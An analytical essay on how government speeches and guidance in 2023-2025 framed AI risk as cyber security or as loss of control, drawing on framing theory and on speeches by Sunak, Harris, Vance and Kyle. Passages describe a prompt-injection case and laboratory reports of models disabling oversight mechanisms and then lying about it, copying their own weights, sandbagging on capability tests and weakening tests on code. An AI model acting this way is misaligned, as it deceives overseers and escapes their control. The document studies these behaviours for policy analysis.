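# Cyber security and loss of control in government policy on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

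## The two framings and the communities behind them

Between 2023 and 2025 governments produced many speeches, summit communiqués and technical guidance documents that described the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In one, the danger is a security problem, with attackers, weak points and established methods of defence. In the other, it is a possible catastrophe in which people lose control of very capable systems and the harm could extend to human extinction. Many texts contain both descriptions, in different proportions.

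Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, and so which problem, cause and remedy the audience sees. The security framing presents AI risk as a matter of adversaries, vulnerabilities and national protection. A minister who talks about stolen AI models, for example, leads listeners towards better security as the remedy. The catastrophic-risk framing presents AI risk as possible harm on a vast scale, with loss of control as its central case. Talk of models that nobody can switch off leads listeners towards testing before release, or towards limits on what companies may build. Governments often add a growth framing, in which AI is mainly an economic opportunity.

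### Two communities

The security community consists of national cyber agencies, intelligence services and the engineers who defend computer systems. Its way of thinking is older than modern AI. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) break a security problem into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. For an AI system, the asset may be the training data, the job the system performs, or the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The adversary may be a criminal group, a foreign state or a malicious employee, and the vulnerability is any weakness the adversary can exploit. The defender tries to keep the asset confidential, unaltered and available.

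Official advice follows the same pattern. In its *Principles for the security of machine learning*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, tells developers to secure their supply chain, keep track of their assets and minimise what an adversary can learn about the system, at each stage from design to retirement. Most of this is cyber hygiene, meaning routine protective practice such as patching, access control, logging and supply-chain checks, applied to AI systems. In the *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the NCSC and its partners also warn of something new, "adversarial machine learning", which means attacks on the learned model itself as well as on the computers that run it.

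The other community consists of researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophe. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace the worry to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Lin and colleagues date its growth into a field called "AI safety" to the mid-2000s, when writers asked how to keep a hypothetical generally intelligent machine beneficial to people. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, took the long-established Machine Intelligence Research Institute as representative of this community. The institute argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would disempower and destroy humanity, and it wants states to halt the development of such systems or regulate it strictly.

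This community reached heads of government through one sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of extinction from AI, as one of several threats to whole societies, like pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Security researchers also signed, including Martin Hellman, a founder of modern cryptography, and Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security. On the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would show how many experts shared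 that concern.

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. Six weeks later, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) also quoted it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, at the end of a list of dangers that began with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber attacks and fraud. He called loss of control the most unlikely and most extreme of these dangers.

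The sentence has 22 words and mentions neither a cause nor a remedy, which probably helped so many people to sign it. This brevity also allowed signatories to mean different things. Two days after publication, the security technologist Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed without believing that AI could cause human extinction. He had read the text as placing AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war. He thought it deserved at least as much effort as future pandemics do, which he called "a really low bar". He feared that AI and robots that act on the physical world would share a flaw, so that one attack would work on all of them. Newspapers reported the statement as a warning of extinction. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of how many of them feared runaway machines.

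These two communities do not cover the whole debate. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a September 2023 essay on the website Schneier on Security, sorted the participants into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors". It proposed telling them apart by their vocabulary, with doomsayers speaking of safety, reformers of ethics or integrity, and warriors of security and competitiveness. Reformers focus on biased policing, discrimination in hiring and badly paid data work, which both the security and the catastrophic-risk framings can leave out. Oldenburg and Papyshev also count three groups, but no separate security group. Theirs are existential-risk proponents, critical scholars of present harms, and "accelerationists" who want no restraint on AI. They argue that each group's story narrows the policies that governments consider. Their evidence is one manifesto from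 each group, which shows what the stories contain but not how far officials absorb them.

### Three meanings of "security"

Officials use the word "security" for three different aims, and a text can pursue one of them while neglecting the others.

System security means protecting AI systems from attackers, and it includes cyber hygiene. Bengio and colleagues use this sense when they define the security of an AI system as resilience to technical interference such as cyber attacks or leaks of the model's source code.

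Public protection means protecting people from attackers who use AI. The essay on the three factions describes this concern as having "a post-9/11 ring to it", with terrorists and criminals getting hold of technologies of mass destruction. Even a perfectly defended AI system does not protect the public if its owner lets anyone use it to learn how to make a poison.

Strategic advantage means staying ahead of rival states, and the essay's example is the fear that the United States will lose an arms race with China. The remedy may be to build faster, which can conflict with every other kind of caution. According to the essay, technologies critical to defence can also usually avoid oversight more easily. Scholars call it securitisation when governments go as far as presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures.

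The theft of a model's weights by a foreign state involves all three aims. It breaches system security, can put a dangerous tool in new hands, and narrows the victim's lead. Even specialists find it hard to keep these aims separate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 20 experts, puts AI's broader role in national strategy outside its main scope. Yet the project the experts ranked as most important was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

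### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example in cyber attacks, fraud or making weapons. Both communities include it in their field. Gekker and colleagues treat evaluating whether a model raises the risk of cyber attacks as part of AI security. Bengio and colleagues define a *safe* AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". A framework by four US senators, reproduced in Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), combines the two vocabularies in one passage that begins with foreign adversaries and terrorists and ends with AI-assisted biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such language was. It does show that a document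 about misuse may come from either community, so comparisons of documents should treat misuse as a separate category.

Loss of control means AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Definitions differ on how hard regaining control must be. Bengio and colleagues use "no clear path" in their glossary, but in their chapter on the subject they require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter wording to reserve the term for catastrophic and existential cases that call for a different kind of emergency response.

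Definitions also differ on how control is lost. The chapter by Bengio and colleagues deals with *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both, and allows for people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. A minister's worry that officials will defer to software therefore counts as loss of control under the Singapore definition but not under the chapter's narrower one.

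Bengio and colleagues argue that active loss of control requires three conditions together: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Security engineers will recognise the deployment condition, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach, and what permissions it holds. Access control, a routine cyber security measure, is therefore also a defence against loss of control.

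### Safety, security and where the distinction fails

The two communities' subjects are usually separated by intent, with safety concerning accidents and security concerning adversaries. Lin and colleagues defend this distinction and illustrate it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Random noise may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that a public formula computes from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and a mismatch reveals the error. This safety measure fails against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can use the same formula to compute a matching number for the altered text. To defeat Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob. Because the two problems look alike but require different tools, Lin and colleagues think that blurring them misdirects research money and regulation.

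Four cases test both this distinction and the definitions above.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a web page for a user, and hidden text on the page tells it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The assistant obeys. Engineers call this technique prompt injection, and Lin and colleagues class a successful one as a security breach. It has an adversary (whoever planted the text), an asset (the emails) and a vulnerability (the model's failure to separate what it reads from what it should obey). It calls for system security, and it is good practice to limit what the assistant may do without permission. It is not a loss of control in the strict sense, because the user can switch the assistant off. Accident and attack still overlap in this case, because Lin and colleagues regard an overly trusting model as a safety flaw that the attacker then exploits.

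When a model helps a novice make a weapon, that is misuse, but it is not always a security failure. Under the intent test, it is one if the novice had to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, because that is an attack on the model. If the model simply answered, the fault lies in how its developer trained or restricted it. The harm to victims is the same in both cases. "Misuse" is the more useful label because it describes what the person did with the system, regardless of how the safeguards failed.

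An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools. Suppose an engineer asks one to tidy a project and it deletes a database without being told to. There is no adversary and no ill intent, so this is a safety failure under the intent test. People may well say that the engineer "lost control" of the agent, but Bengio and colleagues treat such episodes as reliability problems, distinct from scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The engineer can stop the agent and, given a backup, restore the data. Backups and tighter permissions are security hygiene, even though no attacker caused the deletion. A government document that mentions only mishaps of this kind has not discussed loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

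Bengio and colleagues list resistance to being shut down among the things a system might do to continue pursuing goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Researchers have seen simple forms of related behaviour in the laboratory. When given a goal to achieve "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. These episodes are evidence about the capabilities and propensities that a real loss of control would require, but they were not losses of control themselves, since the researchers ran the environment and could end the test. An official who cites them is discussing loss of control as a risk.

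The intent test is hardest to apply to AI systems that pursue misaligned goals. No malicious person need be involved, so Lin and colleagues class this risk, including existential threats, under safety. But unlike accidental errors, some AI systems change their behaviour in response to checks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Defending against such a system requires tools that work against an adversary, whatever one believes about the system's intentions.

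Some security specialists have drawn that conclusion and widened their field. Gekker and colleagues define AI security to include using information security techniques "to contain and control potentially malicious AI agents". Their experts ranked modelling threats in which an advanced AI attacks the infrastructure that hosts it fifth among projects for cost-effectiveness. The breadth of this agenda calls for some caution because several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell testing or monitoring of AI systems, an interest they disclose. Another author, Buck Shlegeris, is from Redwood Research, which works on the risk of AI systems subverting human control, so the widened definition has support in both communities. The same experts ranked a standard taxonomy of terms ninth. Until the field has one, a document with "security" in its title may be about protecting computer systems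 from attack or about keeping AI systems under human control.

### One Chinese word for both

In Chinese, the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that Chinese engineers understand the difference well but have to explain it each time. The research topic "security-informed safety", for example, becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao describes a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker could defeat that claim by planting a malicious software update, but reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may check the list of hazards and never ask how the car verifies its updates. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word for the guarding of people and premises, for security. Zhao concedes the strongest objection, that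 laws and national standards have fixed the present usage, so the proposal leaves official names alone and applies to new academic and engineering writing.

The English title of a Chinese document therefore partly reflects a translator's decision, and the document's framing can only be judged from the risks it describes. Wasil and Durgin call one 2024 technical document on generative AI "Security Requirements", while another English version calls it "Safety Requirements". The contents would fit either title. The document warns providers about models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, which a Western reader would class as loss of control. It also forbids content that incites the subversion of state power, and tells providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. DigiChina's translation (2019)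 of a Chinese think tank's white paper uses "security" for a discussion of AI that begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

### Main events, 2023 to 2025

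- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- 2 November 2023: during the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government launches an AI Safety Institute to evaluate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.
- Late November 2023: the NCSC, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 21 other agencies publish their guidelines for secure AI system development.
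- 15 April 2024: American and allied agencies issue *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which appears beside the NCSC's guidelines and a Singaporean counterpart in the UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.
- September 2024: TC260 issues its AI Safety Governance Framework. A second version follows in 2025, with what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges to be a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks.
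- 14 February 2025: the British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute.

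## How one framing could displace or strengthen the other

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the change could have left staff less time for work on loss of control, or helped them find more money and listeners for it under a name that ministers preferred. Social scientists have theories that predict each outcome, but most of them came from research on news, farming and protest movements, so applying them to government documents on AI is an extrapolation.

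### Limited room

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a fixed "carrying capacity", because a front page holds only so many stories and readers have limited time, money and sympathy. When one problem rises, "one or more others" must decline.

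A problem's rise depends on more than its seriousness. Hilgartner and Bosk also pointed to drama, novelty, fit with a society's culture and politics, and fit with the routines of the organisations that run the arena. A warning of human extinction is dramatic, but it loses novelty each time a minister repeats it. A cyber agency will more readily take up a danger that resembles the ones it already handles. Success in one arena also helps a problem enter others. For example, the 2023 statement on extinction passed from a non-profit's website into speeches by von der Leyen and Sunak.

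Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned the theory into a small mathematical model. Each subject has a visibility, which is its share of all the attention in the arena. At every step the model computes a provisional figure:

provisional visibility = current visibility + α × (current visibility − previous visibility) + random noise

The number α measures how strongly the model favours subjects that are already rising. If α is 1, a subject that has just climbed from 10% to 15% gets a provisional 20%, before noise. The model then sets any negative figure to zero and divides every figure by the total, so that the shares again add up to 100% and any gain for one subject is a loss for others. This trade-off is an assumption of the model, so it is not evidence for the theory. Castaldo and colleagues call their model a "toy model", which they built to clarify the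 idea and did not fit to data.

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) tested the idea. For 48 weeks from June 1990, Zhu counted American news stories about the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, and compared the counts with polls asking people to name the country's most important problem. Deficit news and Gulf news each drew concern away from the other issue, but both increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed the increase to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering the deficit or the war. Zhu still considered competition the general rule. The study covered only three issues, and poll totals cannot show whether individual people changed their minds.

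The recession result matters here because cyber security and loss of control are both about AI, and a speaker can present one as a consequence of the other. The theory of limited room does not predict which subject will be displaced. A minister who adds a passage on cyber security to a speech might cut the passage on loss of control, or one on hospitals.

The space available also depends on the kind of text. A speech can last only as long as the audience will listen, and a communiqué can include only what every signatory accepts, but a guidance document on a website can easily grow by ten pages. The two framings should therefore compete for space more in speeches than in guidance, although the people who write and read guidance also have limited time.

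### Limited worry

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) described the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, under which a person who worries more about one danger worries less about others. Argentine farmers who received a forecast of bad weather worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) considered the existing evidence inconclusive and separated worry from attention, since people may pay less attention to a danger without fearing it any less. The 2026 paper *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* lists rival hypotheses, in which worry spills over from one danger to another or a crisis makes people more alert to risk in general.

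Weber also described a "single action bias", which may matter more for policy. People who worry about a danger tend to take one protective step and then stop, presumably because that step relieves the worry. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray once they have found one abnormality, and miss others. American farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they grew crops, changed how they priced them, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. A government that has published security guidelines for AI may likewise feel it has dealt with AI risk. The bias probably affects a minister's interest more than an agency's work, because an agency employs people whose job is to keep looking for dangers.

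### The argument that extinction talk distracts

In 2023 critics argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June editorial, proposed two ways this happens. The image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. An article in Scientific American argued that company research on existential risk misdirects regulators. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* came closest to explaining why concern about one risk would reduce concern about the other. It argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other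 about where to direct it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument in explicit steps. It begins with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while asking to regulate themselves;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
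- political leaders direct their legislative proposals at future AI.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI has two premises. The first is that such talk has certain effects, and the second is that those effects distract from the harms. If both are true, the conclusion follows. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask of each effect whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

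They agree that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains this better, because it attracted investors and the resulting boom then alarmed people. The extra money could also pay for work on present harms.

Academics and campaigners with no company to protect signed the extinction statement alongside executives. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had, and note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from current harms, but regard such lobbying as normal in profit-making markets.

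There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite two episodes, which are too few to establish how companies usually talk about it. In one, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". In the other, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks.

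The evidence on legislation is stronger because it concerns what politicians did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. All of this evidence comes from the United States.

Even if all four effects occurred, they would cause distraction only if the two concerns competed for a fixed amount of attention. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because rules for today's systems may also reduce existential risk, and a warning about a vast danger leads people to ask about the smaller dangers that could cause it. They concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction. One of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the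 group is not neutral. They find that attention to present harms held steady or grew, but those harms could still have taken up a smaller share of a larger debate.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to Nature on different grounds, arguing that its editorial ignored the consequences of being wrong about extinction. If the risk is real, some loss of attention to other problems may be justified. This argument leaves open whether such a loss occurs.

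### When the rival concern is cyber security

The critics had bias, privacy and jobs in mind. Researchers on bias feared that governments would listen to people who warned of extinction instead of to them. Between cyber security and loss of control, loss of control is more likely to lose government attention, because cyber security already has national agencies, budgets and professional standards.

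The reversed argument would be that a security framing hands AI risk to cyber agencies, which specialise in attackers and vulnerabilities and so recommend better protection. Ministers then see officials acting and stop asking about systems that go wrong without an attacker. Securitisation could strengthen this effect if officials then discussed AI mainly in secret. Every step is open to the kind of question that Swoboda and colleagues asked. For example, an agency may widen its subject, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues did when they counted the containment of malicious AI agents as security. A minister who stops mentioning loss of control may also never have taken it seriously.

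Remedies for cyber threats and loss of control also overlap more than the remedies in the original argument did. Removing bias from training data has little in common with the engineering needed to keep an AI system under human control, whereas access limits, logs and monitoring work against both intruders and misbehaving AI agents. This makes it harder to argue that work on cyber security takes effort away from preventing loss of control.

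This overlap can lead people to treat security as a substitute for work on loss of control. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argued that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" using AI. The Noema essay adds that work on present dangers can help to prevent existential ones. On this view, a government that stops misuse has already done much of what is needed to prevent loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar view, that guarding against careless and malicious people leaves little need for separate work on AI takeover. They object that its defenders have not shown why governments should not do both, and that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligent system. The main question is whether defences against a rogue human would still hold if the adversary were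 the AI system itself.

### Frame bridging

Campaigners often gain support by joining their cause to someone else's. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied religious, peace and neighbourhood movements and identified four ways organisers align their message with what potential supporters already think. One is frame bridging, which Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, define as linking frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected". The ideas are compatible, but the people who hold them do not yet have ties to one another. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, for instance, linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.

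The security and catastrophe communities fit this definition fairly well. Both want powerful models under guard, but they have mostly had different training, employers and vocabulary. An official could bridge the two by describing a misaligned AI system as an insider threat, the security profession's term for someone who abuses legitimate access. Listeners who know how to limit the damage a disloyal employee can do could then start from what they know.

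Bridging the two framings might also help people who warn of catastrophe. In the American nuclear disarmament movement, Benford found that activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. Security work might counter that feeling because it offers practical tasks that a team can finish. Peace groups also made their claims more credible by inviting former members of the defence establishment to speak at rallies. The cryptographer Martin Hellman's signature may have added credibility to the extinction statement in a similar way.

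Benford and Snow also report that movements fell into disputes over purity, efficiency and turf when they stretched their message to cover more concerns. The way a group describes the cause of a problem also tends to narrow the remedies it considers reasonable. A government that treats loss of control as a security problem may give the danger more attention and fund containment and monitoring, but never consider whether companies should build a particular system at all.

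### A shared measure: protecting model weights

Some measures serve both concerns, whether or not anyone connects them. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) recommended audits and human oversight against both present harms and extinction risk. The clearest case in cyber security is protecting the file that holds a model's weights.

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Customers use it through the company's website, where the company filters requests, watches for abuse and can close accounts. These safeguards work only while the weights stay on the company's computers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass on copies that the company cannot recall.

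The defence is ordinary security work. The company encrypts the file of model weights, lets few employees read it, requires two of them to approve any copy and logs every access. It can also cap the speed at which data leaves the machines that store the file. If the file holds one terabyte (a trillion bytes) and the connection carries at most one megabyte (a million bytes) a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to remove it, which gives the company time to notice.

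Protecting model weights from theft matters to people who fear an AI catastrophe. When few organisations hold a dangerous model, a government that wants to require tests or order a pause has to deal only with those organisations. Weight protection also blocks one route to loss of control, in which an AI system copies itself to computers beyond its developer's reach, because an AI agent working inside the company would face the same encryption and slow connection as a human thief.

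Weight protection does nothing, however, about a model that misbehaves while its owner is running it. Suppose the model writes the company's software and quietly weakens the tests that check its work. The model does not need to escape, because it has permission to edit the code, and the access log for the weights file looks normal. To catch or prevent the problem, the company has to test the model's behaviour, monitor its actions and restrict what it may change. Weight protection also does not help if the company itself misuses the model or publishes the weights. It can hinder safety work if the company uses it as a reason to keep independent testers out.

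A government document that recommends protecting model weights may therefore advance action on loss of control without mentioning it. In that case the cyber security framing still strengthens the loss of control framing, but counting mentions of loss of control would miss the effect.

### What the theories predict in documents

Any comparison of documents has to separate the share of text on a subject from the amount. Suppose a minister's speech on AI has 1,000 words, 50 of them about loss of control, and the next year's speech has 2,000 words, 60 of them about loss of control. The amount has risen by a fifth, but the share has fallen from 5% to 3%. A critic could correctly say that the minister now gives the subject less weight, even though an official could point out that the minister is saying more about it than before. If the second speech instead had 500 words, 40 of them about loss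 of control, the share would have risen to 8% although the amount had fallen.

Shares of text have the same built-in trade-off as the model by Castaldo and colleagues. They add up to 100%, so when the share for cyber hygiene rises, some other share must fall, even if the drafters deleted nothing. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. Stronger evidence would be drafters cutting a passage on loss of control as they added one on security, in a text of similar length and purpose. The amount of text can mislead too, since few people may read a paragraph deep in a long document. Share is probably the better guide for speeches, where listeners judge priorities by emphasis. For guidance documents, it matters more whether the text contains a clear instruction.

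| Mechanism | Expected in successive documents | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited room | In speeches of similar length, security passages grow and loss-of-control passages shrink; guidance changes less | Both passages grow, and subjects other than AI lose the words |
| Finite pool of worry | After a frightening cyber attack, language about loss of control becomes calmer, even where there is space for it | Alarm about both rises after the attack |
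| Single action bias | After the first security guidelines, later texts cite them and propose little more | Further measures against loss of control soon follow |
| Frame bridging | Loss of control appears in security documents, in the same passages and the same vocabulary | The subjects stay in separate documents with unrelated remedies |
| Shared measures | More recommendations work against both dangers, whether or not the text mentions loss of control | Security recommendations deal only with outside attackers |

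The finite pool of worry is the hardest of these to detect in documents, because officials can write calmly about something that frightens them.

### Two traps

A third framing, such as economic growth, may displace both of the others. Suppose a minister's 1,000-word speech has 200 words on cyber security, 100 on loss of control and 200 on growth, and a speech of the same length a year later has 100, 50 and 500. Both dangers have lost half their words, while growth has gained 300. A reader who looked only at the two dangers might blame security for the decline in loss of control, because security still gets twice as many words. A study of crowding out between the two dangers therefore has to count growth separately.

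Rising AI ability can cause the opposite mistake. When a new model can find flaws in software and also work for hours without supervision, drafters have reason to write more about both cyber attacks and loss of control. This looks like reinforcement even if neither subject affected the other. Swoboda and colleagues made a similar point about investment and talk of extinction, which rose together after ChatGPT. Castaldo and colleagues left outside shocks such as wars out of their model, and they advise anyone who applies it to real data to control for them.

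A common cause can also hide crowding out. A government's text on loss of control might grow from 50 words to 60 when it would have grown to 90 without competition from security. Nobody can observe the missing 30 words, so the nearest substitute is comparing governments that faced the same new models at the same time and framed them differently. Those governments may also differ in other ways that affect what they say about loss of control, such as the party in power or the size of the country's AI industry.

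## Government speeches

Cyber security and loss of control would be most likely to compete for attention in speeches, because a speaker has to choose which dangers to mention, in what order, and how much reassurance to add. Speeches show the priorities that a government presents in public. They are much weaker evidence of policy, because a minister can change the emphasis without reassigning any staff, and officials can work on a problem for years without anyone mentioning it in a speech. A few prominent speeches also cannot show how often ministers in general raise a subject.

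### Sunak and Harris, autumn 2023

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said at the Royal Society that it would have been easier to give a speech about AI's opportunities. He talked about risk first, drawing on papers his government had just published, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He spent three sentences on misuse, hedged only by the word "could". He mentioned cyber attacks once, in a list of crimes with disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse.

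Sunak discussed loss of control last, giving it roughly 160 of the speech's 2,170 words, compared with about 45 for all kinds of misuse together. But more than a quarter of those 160 words were reassurance. Straight after quoting the extinction statement, he said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He then argued that leaders had to act anyway because the consequences would be so serious.

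Sunak proposed the same response to every risk he listed. The government would test new models through an AI Safety Institute, propose an international panel of scientists, and not "rush to regulate". He did not ask companies to secure their own systems. About a third of the speech was about growth, including almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers.

Critics thought even this much attention to catastrophe was excessive. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported on a panel held the day before, where Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI said the emphasis on frontier risks narrowed attention to "a small basket of speculative risks". Other panellists raised market power and the working conditions of people who label data. The article reported no complaints that cyber security was getting too little attention.

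Six days after Sunak spoke, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a broader speech at the American embassy in London. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) describes cyber attacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. Harris said people often called these the "existential threats of AI" because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She never mentioned AI systems escaping human control. Because she applied the word "existential" only to misuse, anyone who searched speeches for that word would wrongly count hers as a speech about loss of control.

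She then extended the word "existential" to individuals, asking whether it did not also apply to an elderly man removed from his health plan by a faulty algorithm, or a young father sent to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover everything from threats to humanity to harms against individuals. In background notes reproduced by The American Presidency Project (2023), a White House official said one of the speech's main goals was to define AI safety across "the full spectrum of risk".

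Harris proposed more varied remedies than Sunak. Developers would have to give the government the results of their safety tests, a new US AI Safety Institute would write testing standards, and Congress should pass laws. She mentioned cyber security briefly, in a list of voluntary commitments under which companies would report vulnerabilities in their models and protect the models from "bad actors". She devoted only a few sentences to the benefits of AI, mostly in medicine, farming and fighting climate change.

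In speeches on AI given the same week, Sunak separated misuse from loss of control and expressed uncertainty only about loss of control, while Harris left out loss of control and focused on present harms. Neither leader spent more than a sentence or two on cyber security, so nothing in either speech suggests that it pushed loss of control aside.

### Vance in Paris

In February 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, his vice president spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, opened by saying he would discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he described as the theme of an earlier conference. He argued that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should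 create jobs for American workers.

Most of Vance's 2,364-word speech was about growth. About 230 words dealt with security, focusing on "hostile foreign adversaries" who, he said, steal AI, use it for surveillance and propaganda, and sell cheap equipment that lets them into other countries' networks. He proposed protecting American chips and AI from theft and stopping adversaries from acquiring powerful systems. In the terms set out earlier, he treated security as strategic advantage, with some system security to support it. He gave no advice on how a company or a ministry should protect the AI it uses.

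Vance did not mention loss of control. He closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. The comparison leaves little room for loss of control, because a sabre does nothing by itself and its danger depends on who holds it.

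Vance also made a crowding-out argument, treating attention as limited and giving growth priority. He said that concerns about safety did not "go out the window", "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity. Earlier he had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect their own position, a point that critics of extinction talk had made in 2023 from a very different political position. Associated Press (2025) called the speech a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks and reported that the United States had not joined the summit's statement.

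### Kyle in Munich

Three days later, on 14 February, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. His speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, opened in a similar tone to Vance's. "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists," he said, and promised jobs, higher productivity and a smaller state. The opening and a few later lines on growth made up about a seventh of the roughly 1,270 words.

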